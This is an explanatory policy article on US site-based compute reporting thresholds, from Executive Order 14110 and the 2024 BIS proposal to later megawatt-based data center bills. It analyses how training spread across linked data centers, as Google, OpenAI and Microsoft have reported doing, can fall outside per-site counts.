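# Site-based compute thresholds and AI training spread across several data centers

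## What a site threshold measures and how training spreads over chips

A site threshold is a level of computing capacity at one data center or cluster above which a legal duty applies, usually to report the facility and its capacity to a government. Site thresholds entered US policy in 2023 as a way for officials to learn who could train the most powerful AI models. They work well if each powerful model is trained at one powerful facility. But developers now also train single models across several linked data centers, so measuring each site separately may miss the largest training runs.

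Executive Order 14110 (2023), President Biden's order on AI, set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which applied to each data center separately. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the order's definition of a cluster as machines in a single data center with fast links between them. Under that definition, a company with four data centers in four states, each with four-fifths of the threshold capacity, would have had nothing to report. Yet with fast enough fiber between them, the four sites could train one model together, using 3.2 times the threshold capacity.

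### Capacity and training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the capacity of hardware, which is the same whether a site is training a model or idle. Site thresholds use FLOP/s, while run thresholds, which attach duties to the model or its developer, use FLOP.

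Time connects the two:

time = training compute / (capacity × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they achieve during training. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

A site at the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second at 40% utilization. At that rate, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the total at which the same order required developers to report a model. The four smaller data centers, working together at the same utilization, would need nine days.

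Sastry and colleagues note that an official who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a system of a given size. The answer depends on how long the run may take. One of the four unreported sites alone would reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, only a week later than a site at the threshold. Setting a site threshold therefore means choosing how fast a developer may complete a large run without notice, and a developer willing to wait can stay under it without linking sites.

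Because chips differ, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a public database of AI data centers, puts one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s for calculations with 8-bit numbers. On that basis 10^20 FLOP/s is about 50,500 H100s. (With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so the same capacity takes twice as many.)

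That was a very large site in 2023. In August 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's records had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and that maximum has doubled every seven months since. By late November 2026 the largest by computing power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 22 times the old reporting level. At 40% utilization, such a site performs 10^26 FLOP in about 32 hours.

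### Why regulators counted by site

Algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy at almost no cost, but hardware can't be copied that way. Sastry and colleagues built their case for governing AI through computing power on this difference. When they wrote, the largest AI clusters had tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s that needed more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the builder has to apply for permits and a power supply. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough that a regulator could hope to keep a list of them.

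The site also had an operator whom a government could hold responsible. Whoever possesses a chip can cut off the people who use it, so a government that finds the building can question or instruct the operator. Capacity is easy to check too, because an inspector can count the chips and look up their rated speed.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some data centers might be underground or inside other industrial plants, and that finding a data center does not reveal which models it trains. They add in a footnote that training spread across many data centers could undermine detectability if it became practical.

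Epoch AI's database shows roughly how much outsiders can detect today. Its researchers search satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, then check local permit files. They estimate that on December 3, 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The sites they expect to miss include those under 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of capacity. They also often cannot tell who uses a site they have found, because rental deals between AI companies and data center owners tend to be secret.

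At the efficiency of Colossus 2, whose computing equipment draws 946 megawatts, a site at the old reporting level of 10^20 FLOP/s needs about 43 megawatts. With actual H100s, at the server power that Sastry and colleagues use, it needs about 64. Both figures are below 100 megawatts, so outside observers could overlook a site at or just below the old reporting level. A government would depend heavily on what the operator of such a site chose to declare.

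It is also not obvious where one site ends. Epoch AI groups buildings together if they are close to each other (less than 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if no network connects them. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is one such group. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, some of them rapid-deployment structures, with miles of fiber between them. Meta operates the whole cluster as a single machine and trained its Muse models on the first phase. The cluster would count as several medium-sized facilities if a rule treated each building as a site, but as one of the largest facilities in the world if the rule treated the campus as one site.

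### How one model trains on many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. They use the errors to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. They then adjust all the parameters slightly according to the gradient and take the next batch. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts about 235,000 such updates.

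Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, called a replica. Each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, so they are identical again before the next step. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if a single machine had processed the whole batch, and the mathematics does not depend on where the replicas are.

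A gradient is valid for the parameters at which the chips computed it. If replicas skip the averaging, each fits its own share of the data and their parameters diverge. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that simply synchronizing less often therefore seriously harms the model. Ordinary training synchronizes at every step, which requires more communication. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, is meant to let replicas take many steps between synchronizations without harming the model.

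Kryś and colleagues give two examples of how synchronization reduces computing time, both for a batch that takes 4 seconds to process. If synchronization inside a cluster adds 1 second, the chips lose 20% of their time. If the replicas are at different sites connected over the public internet and synchronization takes 60 seconds, the chips compute for only 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. This loss lowers utilization in the formula above. If the 10^20 FLOP/s in the worked example were split among sites with such connections, the 29 days would become about 463, even though the nominal capacity would be the same.

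The bandwidth needed between sites depends on the size of the model and the length of each training step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for ordinary data parallelism between two data centers, with a model of 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When each step takes 1 second of computation, it puts the required bandwidth at 85 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time and 391 to keep them busy 99% of the time. With 5-second steps, the range falls to between 17 and 49 gigabits per second. Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training DeepSeek-V3 with an exchange after every batch would take about 5,000 years.

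Companies that own data centers can link them with their own or leased fiber instead of the public internet. Distance then adds fairly little delay, because light in fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers and data parallelism needs one round of exchange per step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 23 sites with a combined 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the sites would complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Each batch would take roughly 5 seconds, and the design allows a quarter of a second for synchronization.

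Splitting a single replica between sites is much harder. Developers routinely split replicas within a data center, since a large model does not fit on one chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within each layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Over 1,000 kilometers, a model with 100 layers and just one exchange per layer in each direction would lose a second to the travel time of light on every pass through the network, before counting the time to transmit any data. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, so fewer results travel between sites, but later groups wait for earlier ones and the traffic recurs many times within a step. It can still work over slow links. Pluralis Research, a startup, has trained a model of about 8 billion parameters this way by compressing what passes between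 layers. For a company with several large sites, it is easier to put at least one full replica at each. Google did roughly this for its first Gemini models. According to Lockwood, each group of 4,096 Google chips held one replica, and data parallelism joined the groups within and across data centers.

A full replica needs far fewer chips than today's large clusters contain. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 H100s. Working data adds to that, but the total is still a tiny fraction of the 50,500 chips at the old US reporting level, so a site far below that level can have enough memory to take part in a very large run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters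 as one possible response. Such a limit would restrict a site's ability to hold a replica, which is the only thing each site must have in full.

### Multi-site and decentralized training

Two different activities use these techniques, and writers often give them the same name. Kryś and colleagues proposed distinguishing them. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant pools of chips. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the computers and no central body coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents.

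The terms are not yet standard. Engineers have long used "distributed" for any training on more than one chip, which now includes every large model. Epoch AI and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* use "decentralized" for training by a company that links its own campuses. "Multi-site training" is a plainer name for training across several sites under one coordinator.

Companies train across several sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are now pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centers. Decentralized projects instead aim to pool computers that no single participant could afford. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these projects used about a thousandth of the training compute of the leading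 models.

The important difference for a regulator is whether anyone is in charge of the run. The organization behind a multi-site run knows every site involved and could report them all if the law required it. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing policy, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even when they spread it over many locations. On that view, a government can track the owners and their chip purchases instead of relying on site thresholds. This seems right for companies that openly build their own data centers, but tracking owners works less well against compute structuring, in which a developer deliberately divides a run among several cloud providers so that no part reaches a threshold. Each provider then sees what looks like an ordinary customer, and Kryś and colleagues expect detection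 to be hard unless the providers share information.

Decentralized training may leave regulators with no organization to question. The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions, since Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025, and a startup such as Prime Intellect still organizes its runs. A law could place a duty on that startup, but not by counting capacity at the startup's own site, because other people own the chips.

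## US rules that count computing power by site

Executive Order 14110 set three conditions for a reportable computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Its machines had to be in a single data center, be connected by "data center networking" of more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. These conditions were provisional, since the order required the Secretary of Commerce to write new ones and keep them up to date.

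The order separately required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences), regardless of how many sites they used. A US company that spread such a run over ten data centers still had to report the model, even if none of the ten held a reportable cluster. But in that case no one had to report the clusters, which removed a check that did not depend on the developer, since the cluster duty also covered cloud companies and other owners who rent out chips.

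The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until the department set other criteria, a model counted only if it met both tests, meaning that it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer could therefore rent chips in several data centers, each below 10^20 operations per second, and train a model of any size that would not count. This gap was worse than the domestic one because a customer with no presence in the United States might have had no reporting duty of its own.

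*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article Harned wrote for the law firm Fenwick while the order was still in force, cited DiPaCo, a Google method for training parts of a model in different places. Harned thought such advances might let developers train frontier models without triggering the order's duties on clusters. Harned also noted that California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same network and capacity figures but did not require the computers to be in a single data center.

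### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, first conducted a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would require regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rule kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for computing capacity. It raised the threshold for network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center.

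These changes have opposite effects. The higher network figure exempts clusters with slower connections, but without a location condition, a cluster can extend beyond one facility. BIS gave no reason for either change. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's summary for clients, called the new cluster threshold higher than the old one and compared only the network speeds. But for a company with several linked campuses, the threshold could have been much lower.

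Chips spend most of their training time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The proposal counts each such step as two operations, as chipmakers do. Counting it as one would have halved a cluster's calculated capacity. The proposal also excludes speed gains from sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, but developers rarely train large models with it.

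Under the proposal, a US company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it had conducted a large training run or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Mayer Brown noted that the penalties for not complying could include a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The definition of a covered company included foreign branches, so a US company's campus abroad could have belonged to the same cluster as its campuses at home.

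BIS listed four topics that its questions had to cover: training activities, control of the finished model's parameters, the results of safety tests, and other safety or national security matters. The list does not mention where a cluster is or how its parts are linked. BIS could have asked about those too, but unless it did, a company with one cluster spread across three campuses would not have had to disclose that layout.

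### Where a linked cluster ends

Both texts use the phrase "transitively connected" without defining it. In mathematics, a relation is transitive if, whenever A is related to B and B to C, A is also related to C. In a network, this means two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast enough links joins them, even if they have no direct link. Any rule about clusters needs to count indirect connections, because servers in a data center mostly connect to switches, which connect to other switches. No large cluster would meet a rule that required a direct cable between every pair of machines.

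A cluster consists of all the machines that can be reached from any one of them over links above the required speed, and its capacity is their combined capacity. The order limited a cluster to one data center, but under the proposal it could extend over fiber to other campuses. A company with campuses in Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix would have a single cluster if fast links connected Atlanta to Dallas and Dallas to Phoenix.

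That depends on whether a link between campuses is "data center networking", which the proposal does not define either. Engineers often use the phrase for the switches and cables inside a facility and call a link between facilities "data center interconnect". Under that usage, a fiber link between two campuses would not count, however fast, and BIS would have changed little by dropping the location condition.

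The wider reading seems better, at least where a company runs two campuses as one machine. The order used "data center networking" in the same sentence as "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The second phrase, which BIS removed, would have been redundant if such networking could exist only within one data center. BIS also wrote only "networking" when it described the cluster threshold in the proposal's preamble, and that word plainly includes fiber between campuses. But the preamble was not the binding text, and a company facing a fine could have argued that "data center" must narrow the meaning of "networking".

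Even on the wider reading, it is unclear whether each channel or the whole connection has to exceed 300 gigabits per second. Companies often carry traffic between campuses on several parallel channels. Four channels of 100 gigabits per second provide 400 in total, but no single channel exceeds 300. If the threshold applied to each channel, an operator could have kept its campuses legally separate by using smaller channels, with no effect on training.

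The speed of a link is also a poor guide to whether two sites can train a model together. Suppose two campuses share one link of 400 gigabits per second and train a model with a trillion parameters by ordinary data parallelism. At 16 bits per parameter, each campus has to send 16 trillion bits after every step, which takes 40 seconds. If a step takes 5 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle almost 90% of the time, yet the rule would count the campuses as one cluster. Training the small model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, with 5-second steps, can keep the chips almost fully busy over a link slower than either network figure, and low-communication training needs even less bandwidth. A developer could therefore have trained a model across sites that neither text would have counted as one cluster.

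### What the commenters asked for

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024. The main industry groups wrote mostly about paperwork. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) both asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them annually. BIS had estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which SIIA and CCIA considered too low. They also asked for a consistent method of measuring training compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but neither discussed training across several sites.

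Both associations did ask what a company must do about a cluster that it has already reported and still uses. CCIA proposed a short confirmation that the cluster was still operating. However, linking campuses can make a cluster grow without any new hardware. A company that connected two existing sites of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would go from no reportable cluster to one of 1.2 × 10^20. The proposed reporting duty applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Connecting two existing sites probably counts as developing one, but this is not stated in the text.

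The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models (Omaar, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). This objection also applies to thresholds for training runs, regardless of how many sites are used.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, came closest to addressing the multi-site problem. Writing on its behalf, Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, recommended that BIS create a registry of large collections of AI chips, which would show the "distributed computational capacity across the country". But Chaudhry used the executive order's definition of a large collection, which required the chips to be in a single data center. The registry would therefore have restored the condition that BIS had just left out, and a company could have stayed off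 it by keeping each site small.

Two of Chaudhry's other requests would have done more. One was that data centers report the type and number of their chips, with no minimum size stated. The other was that developers report the hardware they used for any training run above the threshold. To answer truthfully, a developer would have had to list every site in the run, regardless of its size or the speed of its links, so BIS would not have needed to decide where a cluster ends.

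BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the order that the rule was meant to carry out was revoked. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, which BIS had cited as its authority to demand information from companies. The disagreement over what counts as one cluster never reached a court or an enforcement office.

### Three sites of 40,000 H100s

A worked example shows how much depends on these definitions. Suppose that a US company owns three data centers in different states, each with 40,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Each site therefore has a capacity of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the three together have 1.2 × 10^20. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they deliver:

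1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is four times the run threshold. The company would have had to report the model under both the executive order and the proposed rule. Under the order, it would not have had to report any of the hardware, because each data center had only 40% of the reportable capacity. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to report the hardware if links of more than 300 gigabits per second joined all three sites and counted as data center networking. If the links were slower, or a fast link joined only two of the sites, no cluster would have reached 10^20 FLOP/s.

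The answer could also depend on who owns the sites. If three cloud companies each owned one site and rented it to the same developer, none of them would possess the whole cluster. The proposal does not specify whether the developer, as a renter, would have come "into possession" of the cluster.

Neither the order nor the proposal names a number format, though the choice matters about as much as the links. Rating an H100 at 8-bit precision doubles its capacity, and 8-bit training is practical, since DeepSeek used it for much of V3's training. Counting sparsity, which the proposal excludes but the order does not mention, doubles the rated speed again.

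| How the operator rates the chips | One site (FLOP/s) | Three sites (FLOP/s) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 7.9 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 1.6 × 10^20 | 4.7 × 10^20 | 25,300 |

With an 8-bit rating, each site is still below the threshold, but any two together are above it. With an 8-bit rating that assumes sparsity, each site would have been reportable under the order by itself. An operator could have objected that the order covered capacity "for training AI", and that sparsity adds nothing to most training. Still, the same building could hold either two-fifths or eight-fifths of the reportable capacity, depending on which line of the chip's data sheet the operator used. The choice of rating does not change the size of the training run, which is 4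 × 10^26 operations if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic.

One of the three data centers could also complete a large run alone: in the same 100 days, it delivers about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It passes the run threshold after 73 days, although its 16-bit capacity is well under half the site threshold. The general relation follows from the formula for training time:

capacity per site = training compute / (utilization × time × number of sites)

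For a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, one site needs 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s to finish in 100 days. To identify every site able to do this, a government would have had to set the threshold at about 29,000 H100s, measured at 16-bit precision, instead of 101,000. The figure falls to about 15,000 if the developer takes 200 days, or about 9,750 if it uses three sites for 100 days. A lower threshold can account for a longer run or a known number of sites, but no threshold is low enough to work however many sites a developer might use. Each reduction also brings in more data centers that only run finished models for users.

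### Bills that count megawatts

Since the revocation, federal proposals about data centers have turned to electricity and water. They also set duties by site, usually with a threshold in megawatts. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 White House order meant to speed up construction, defines a data center project as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI.

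A site is a natural unit for these purposes. Electricity reaches a data center through a particular substation, and the local utility may have to build lines or power plants to supply it. Its water often comes from a nearby source, and neighbors hear the cooling fans. The operator can measure all of this at the property line. *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency*, a U.S. Senate amendment by Senator Richard Durbin, defines a data center's energy use as the kilowatt-hours it consumes "on site".

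Dividing the chips among sites also changes the demand on local power grids. At the server power that Sastry and colleagues use, 120,000 H100s in one town add about 152 megawatts to the local grid, before cooling. Placing 40,000 in each of three states instead adds about 51 megawatts to each of three grids. Residents have reason to care about this difference, but a regulator interested in the model does not, because the training run takes 4 × 10^26 operations in both cases.

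Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require annual environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) contrasts it with a 2024 Senate bill that had no power threshold and made participation voluntary. The new bill's Senate companion, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, defines an AI data center as a facility or group of facilities on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". The facilities must also house equipment for training AI models or running them at scale.

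Unlike the 2023 order, this definition includes an aggregation rule, meaning a rule for when to count separate sites as one. How far the rule extends depends on the words "otherwise connected". Because they follow "contiguous" and "adjacent", a court would probably read them as requiring some physical closeness, such as two plots on either side of a road with a shared substation. But a private fiber link also connects two sites in the ordinary sense, and if that were enough, the three data centers in the example would count as one AI data center of about 152 megawatts. The narrower reading fits a bill about local air, water and noise much better, because campuses in different states have separate local effects even if a network links them.

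Each of the example's three sites would still have to report, because 51 megawatts is just over the threshold. With newer chips they might not, since at the efficiency of Colossus 2 the same capacity needs only about 34 megawatts of computing equipment per site. With each generation of chips, a site can therefore hold more computing power and stay below a threshold set in megawatts. That is reasonable in a law about electricity, but it makes the law steadily less useful for finding large training runs.

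The reports might still help someone estimate computing power. The Environmental Protection Agency would have to write guidelines for reporting each data center's electricity use and capacity and its "performance per watt", among other things. Multiplying performance per watt by the power of the computing equipment gives an approximate capacity in FLOP/s. The agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information, but operators would probably claim that exception for their chips' performance. None of the listed items would show which sites had worked on the same model.

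Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, introduced at the end of October 2026, would have the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics office, gather and publish information about existing and proposed data centers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators would have to disclose their energy and water use, any supply costs that could be passed on to other customers, and whether the facility is within 1,000 feet of a school, national park, hospital or home. That last question makes sense only for a facility in one place, so the bill's unit is also the site. The fine for missing or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under the BIS proposal.

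Ownership is the most useful item in Vindman's bill for the question of linked sites. With a public list of data centers, their owners and their energy use, an official could group the sites by owner and see which companies had enough total capacity for a very large training run, even if every site was modest. The list would work less well for rented sites. The Beyer-Barragán bill's one-year study of environmental effects would have to examine both ownership and leasing arrangements.

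Representative Debbie Dingell introduced another site-based bill in early December 2026. Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, reports that it would create a federal permit for data centers. Developers would have to disclose a project's expected demand for resources and cover the costs it causes, and residents could comment before the decision. The permit would give the government notice of a site before the chips arrive, which none of the reporting bills guarantees when a company doesn't publicize its project.

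All three bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, and Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill in June.

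## Frontier training across linked data centers

Within two months of the 2023 order, Google disclosed in its technical report *Gemini* (2023) that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, on chips in multiple data centers. Other companies have since described networks built for training across data centers, but they have disclosed much less about which models they trained this way and very little about the distances between sites.

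### Runs that developers have disclosed

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, chips of its own design. The model's replicas, each on its own group of 4,096 chips, synchronized at every step in the usual way, because Google's network was fast enough for this. When hardware failed, the system recovered the model from an intact replica instead of reloading it from storage. Google reported that this raised the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97%. That figure measures how well Google coped with failures, but not how much distance slowed training, because a step that waits for the network still counts as useful.

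A data center can be one building on a campus, so the report alone does not establish that the run used more than one site. But Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that Google had used multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. Transformer noted that the number of sites and the distance between them remained unclear.

Google used the same approach for a later model family. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on groups of 8,960 newer chips in multiple data centers, again synchronized at every step. Hardware failed several times an hour. A failure could previously stop a run for ten minutes or more, but new software let training continue on fewer chips after a pause of tens of seconds. The chips computed for 93.4% of the run, and Google attributed the rest to hardware failures, not to traffic between data centers. That suggests the links slowed training little, though this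 could be because the data centers were close together.

Epoch AI estimated that this run would have taken roughly 2 to 20 of the groups, assuming 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days at 30% utilization. It suspects that the groups were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. These are inferences, because Google published neither the training compute nor the locations.

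At the chip speed that Epoch AI uses, one group performs 8.2 × 10^18 operations per second, so 20 groups perform about 1.6 × 10^20. Divided equally between two data centers, even that largest version of the run would have used only 8.2 × 10^19 at each, which is below the executive order's threshold. The buildings may have held other chips that put them over the threshold, but the run itself did not need a reportable data center.

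OpenAI's first disclosed case is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, mentions Microsoft "supercomputers" in the plural. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, was more explicit in a video that Lockwood transcribes in *GPT 4.5*. He said OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough computing power available. He gave no locations in that passage, however, and two clusters can be side by side. Kryś and colleagues go further than his statement when they use GPT-4.5 as their example of training across distant pools of chips.

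Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also inferred from Microsoft's spending that it and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. Transformer quotes him as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. The contracts are good evidence that Microsoft wanted this ability, but they don't show that any particular run used it.

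Disclosures from 2026 are no more specific. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a network protocol that the company uses to train frontier models in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. A network of this design can connect about 131,000 chips in one cluster, but OpenAI does not mention a training run that spanned more than one of these sites. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, a single campus.

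According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tried training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025, using a form of data parallelism. This was a trial, and it provides little evidence of how often developers train the models they release this way.

### Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft has disclosed more about its network than about the training runs on it. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected a new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin. Both use its Fairwater design, which allows for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips at each site. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) apart.

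The data centers communicate over what Microsoft calls its AI WAN, a wide-area network reserved for AI work. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it newly built and some bought years earlier and repurposed. Companies usually count each strand separately in such figures, and one cable can hold hundreds of strands, so the routes are probably much shorter. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said at a company conference in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. Microsoft has not published how much of that capacity is available between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

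Even a small share of this capacity would be enough for ordinary data parallelism with a large model. Synchronizing a trillion parameters, which took 40 seconds over the single 400-gigabit-per-second link considered earlier, takes 0.04 seconds at 400 terabits per second, or 0.4 seconds with a tenth of that capacity. But Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Synchronizing 100 trillion would take 4 seconds with the full 400 terabits per second, nearly as long as a 5-second computing step. A model that size would need more fiber, longer steps, or one of the methods that reduce communication.

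It is less clear whether one run has spanned the two sites. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described the system as "a network of sites supporting that one job", but the announcement does not name a model trained that way. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers would need to train across regions, and that nobody else had run into the problem yet because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. Google's account of Gemini casts some doubt on the second claim, unless Google's sites were all in one region.

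The timing also makes a full-scale joint run in 2025 unlikely. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), a Russian trade report, dates the official start of the Wisconsin data center to June 2026, seven months after the announcement. OpenAI wrote in May that it was already training on more than one Fairwater supercomputer, so part of the Wisconsin site may have been in use before June.

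"One job" may also cover work that isn't a single synchronized computation. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists several kinds of work now involved in building a model, including pre-training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generating synthetic data. The network lets Microsoft assign these to different sites. The Wisconsin site could produce training data for a model while the Atlanta site updates its parameters, and the two would exchange far less data than two replicas do. Both sites would contribute to the same model, so a site-by-site count would still miss part of the computation used to build it.

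### What distance costs

For two sites, a rough formula gives the time that one synchronization takes:

synchronization time = length of fiber × 5 microseconds per kilometer + data to send / bandwidth

The first term is the time light takes to travel through the fiber, which engineering cannot eliminate. Between Wisconsin and Atlanta, it is at least 5.6 milliseconds in ordinary fiber, and more if the cable does not follow a straight line. The second term depends on how much fiber and equipment a company buys.

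Each connection also adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, as Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer. Epoch AI puts this delay at about 28 microseconds per site for the optical equipment. That adds up to less than a millisecond for two dozen sites, but it would become an obstacle with thousands.

Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and built Fairwater on two floors to shorten the cables between racks, yet it also connects the building to another one five states away. These choices are compatible because chips that share a replica exchange data many times within a step, so tens of meters matter, whereas separate replicas exchange data only once per step.

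Lost data can matter more than distance. In synchronous training, all replicas send their gradients at about the same time, and every chip waits for the last piece to arrive. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, explains that ordinary links between data centers cannot absorb such bursts without delays or losses, and that losing even a tiny fraction of the data leaves expensive chips idle. Haim works for DriveNets, a company that sells networking systems for this purpose. ("Scale-across" is the industry's name for joining AI clusters at different sites. Shilov lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies now pursuing it.)

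In a smaller case, the cloud company WhiteFiber runs two data centers in Georgia, 83 kilometers apart, as a single cluster over a network supplied by DriveNets. The vendors give the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its measured round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds, close to the 0.83 milliseconds that Haim calculates for light alone. At that capacity, one site can send about 15 gigabytes before any reply arrives from the other. If a switch at the far end is overloaded, notice reaches the sender only after it has sent all of this, so the network needs somewhere to hold the data in the meantime.

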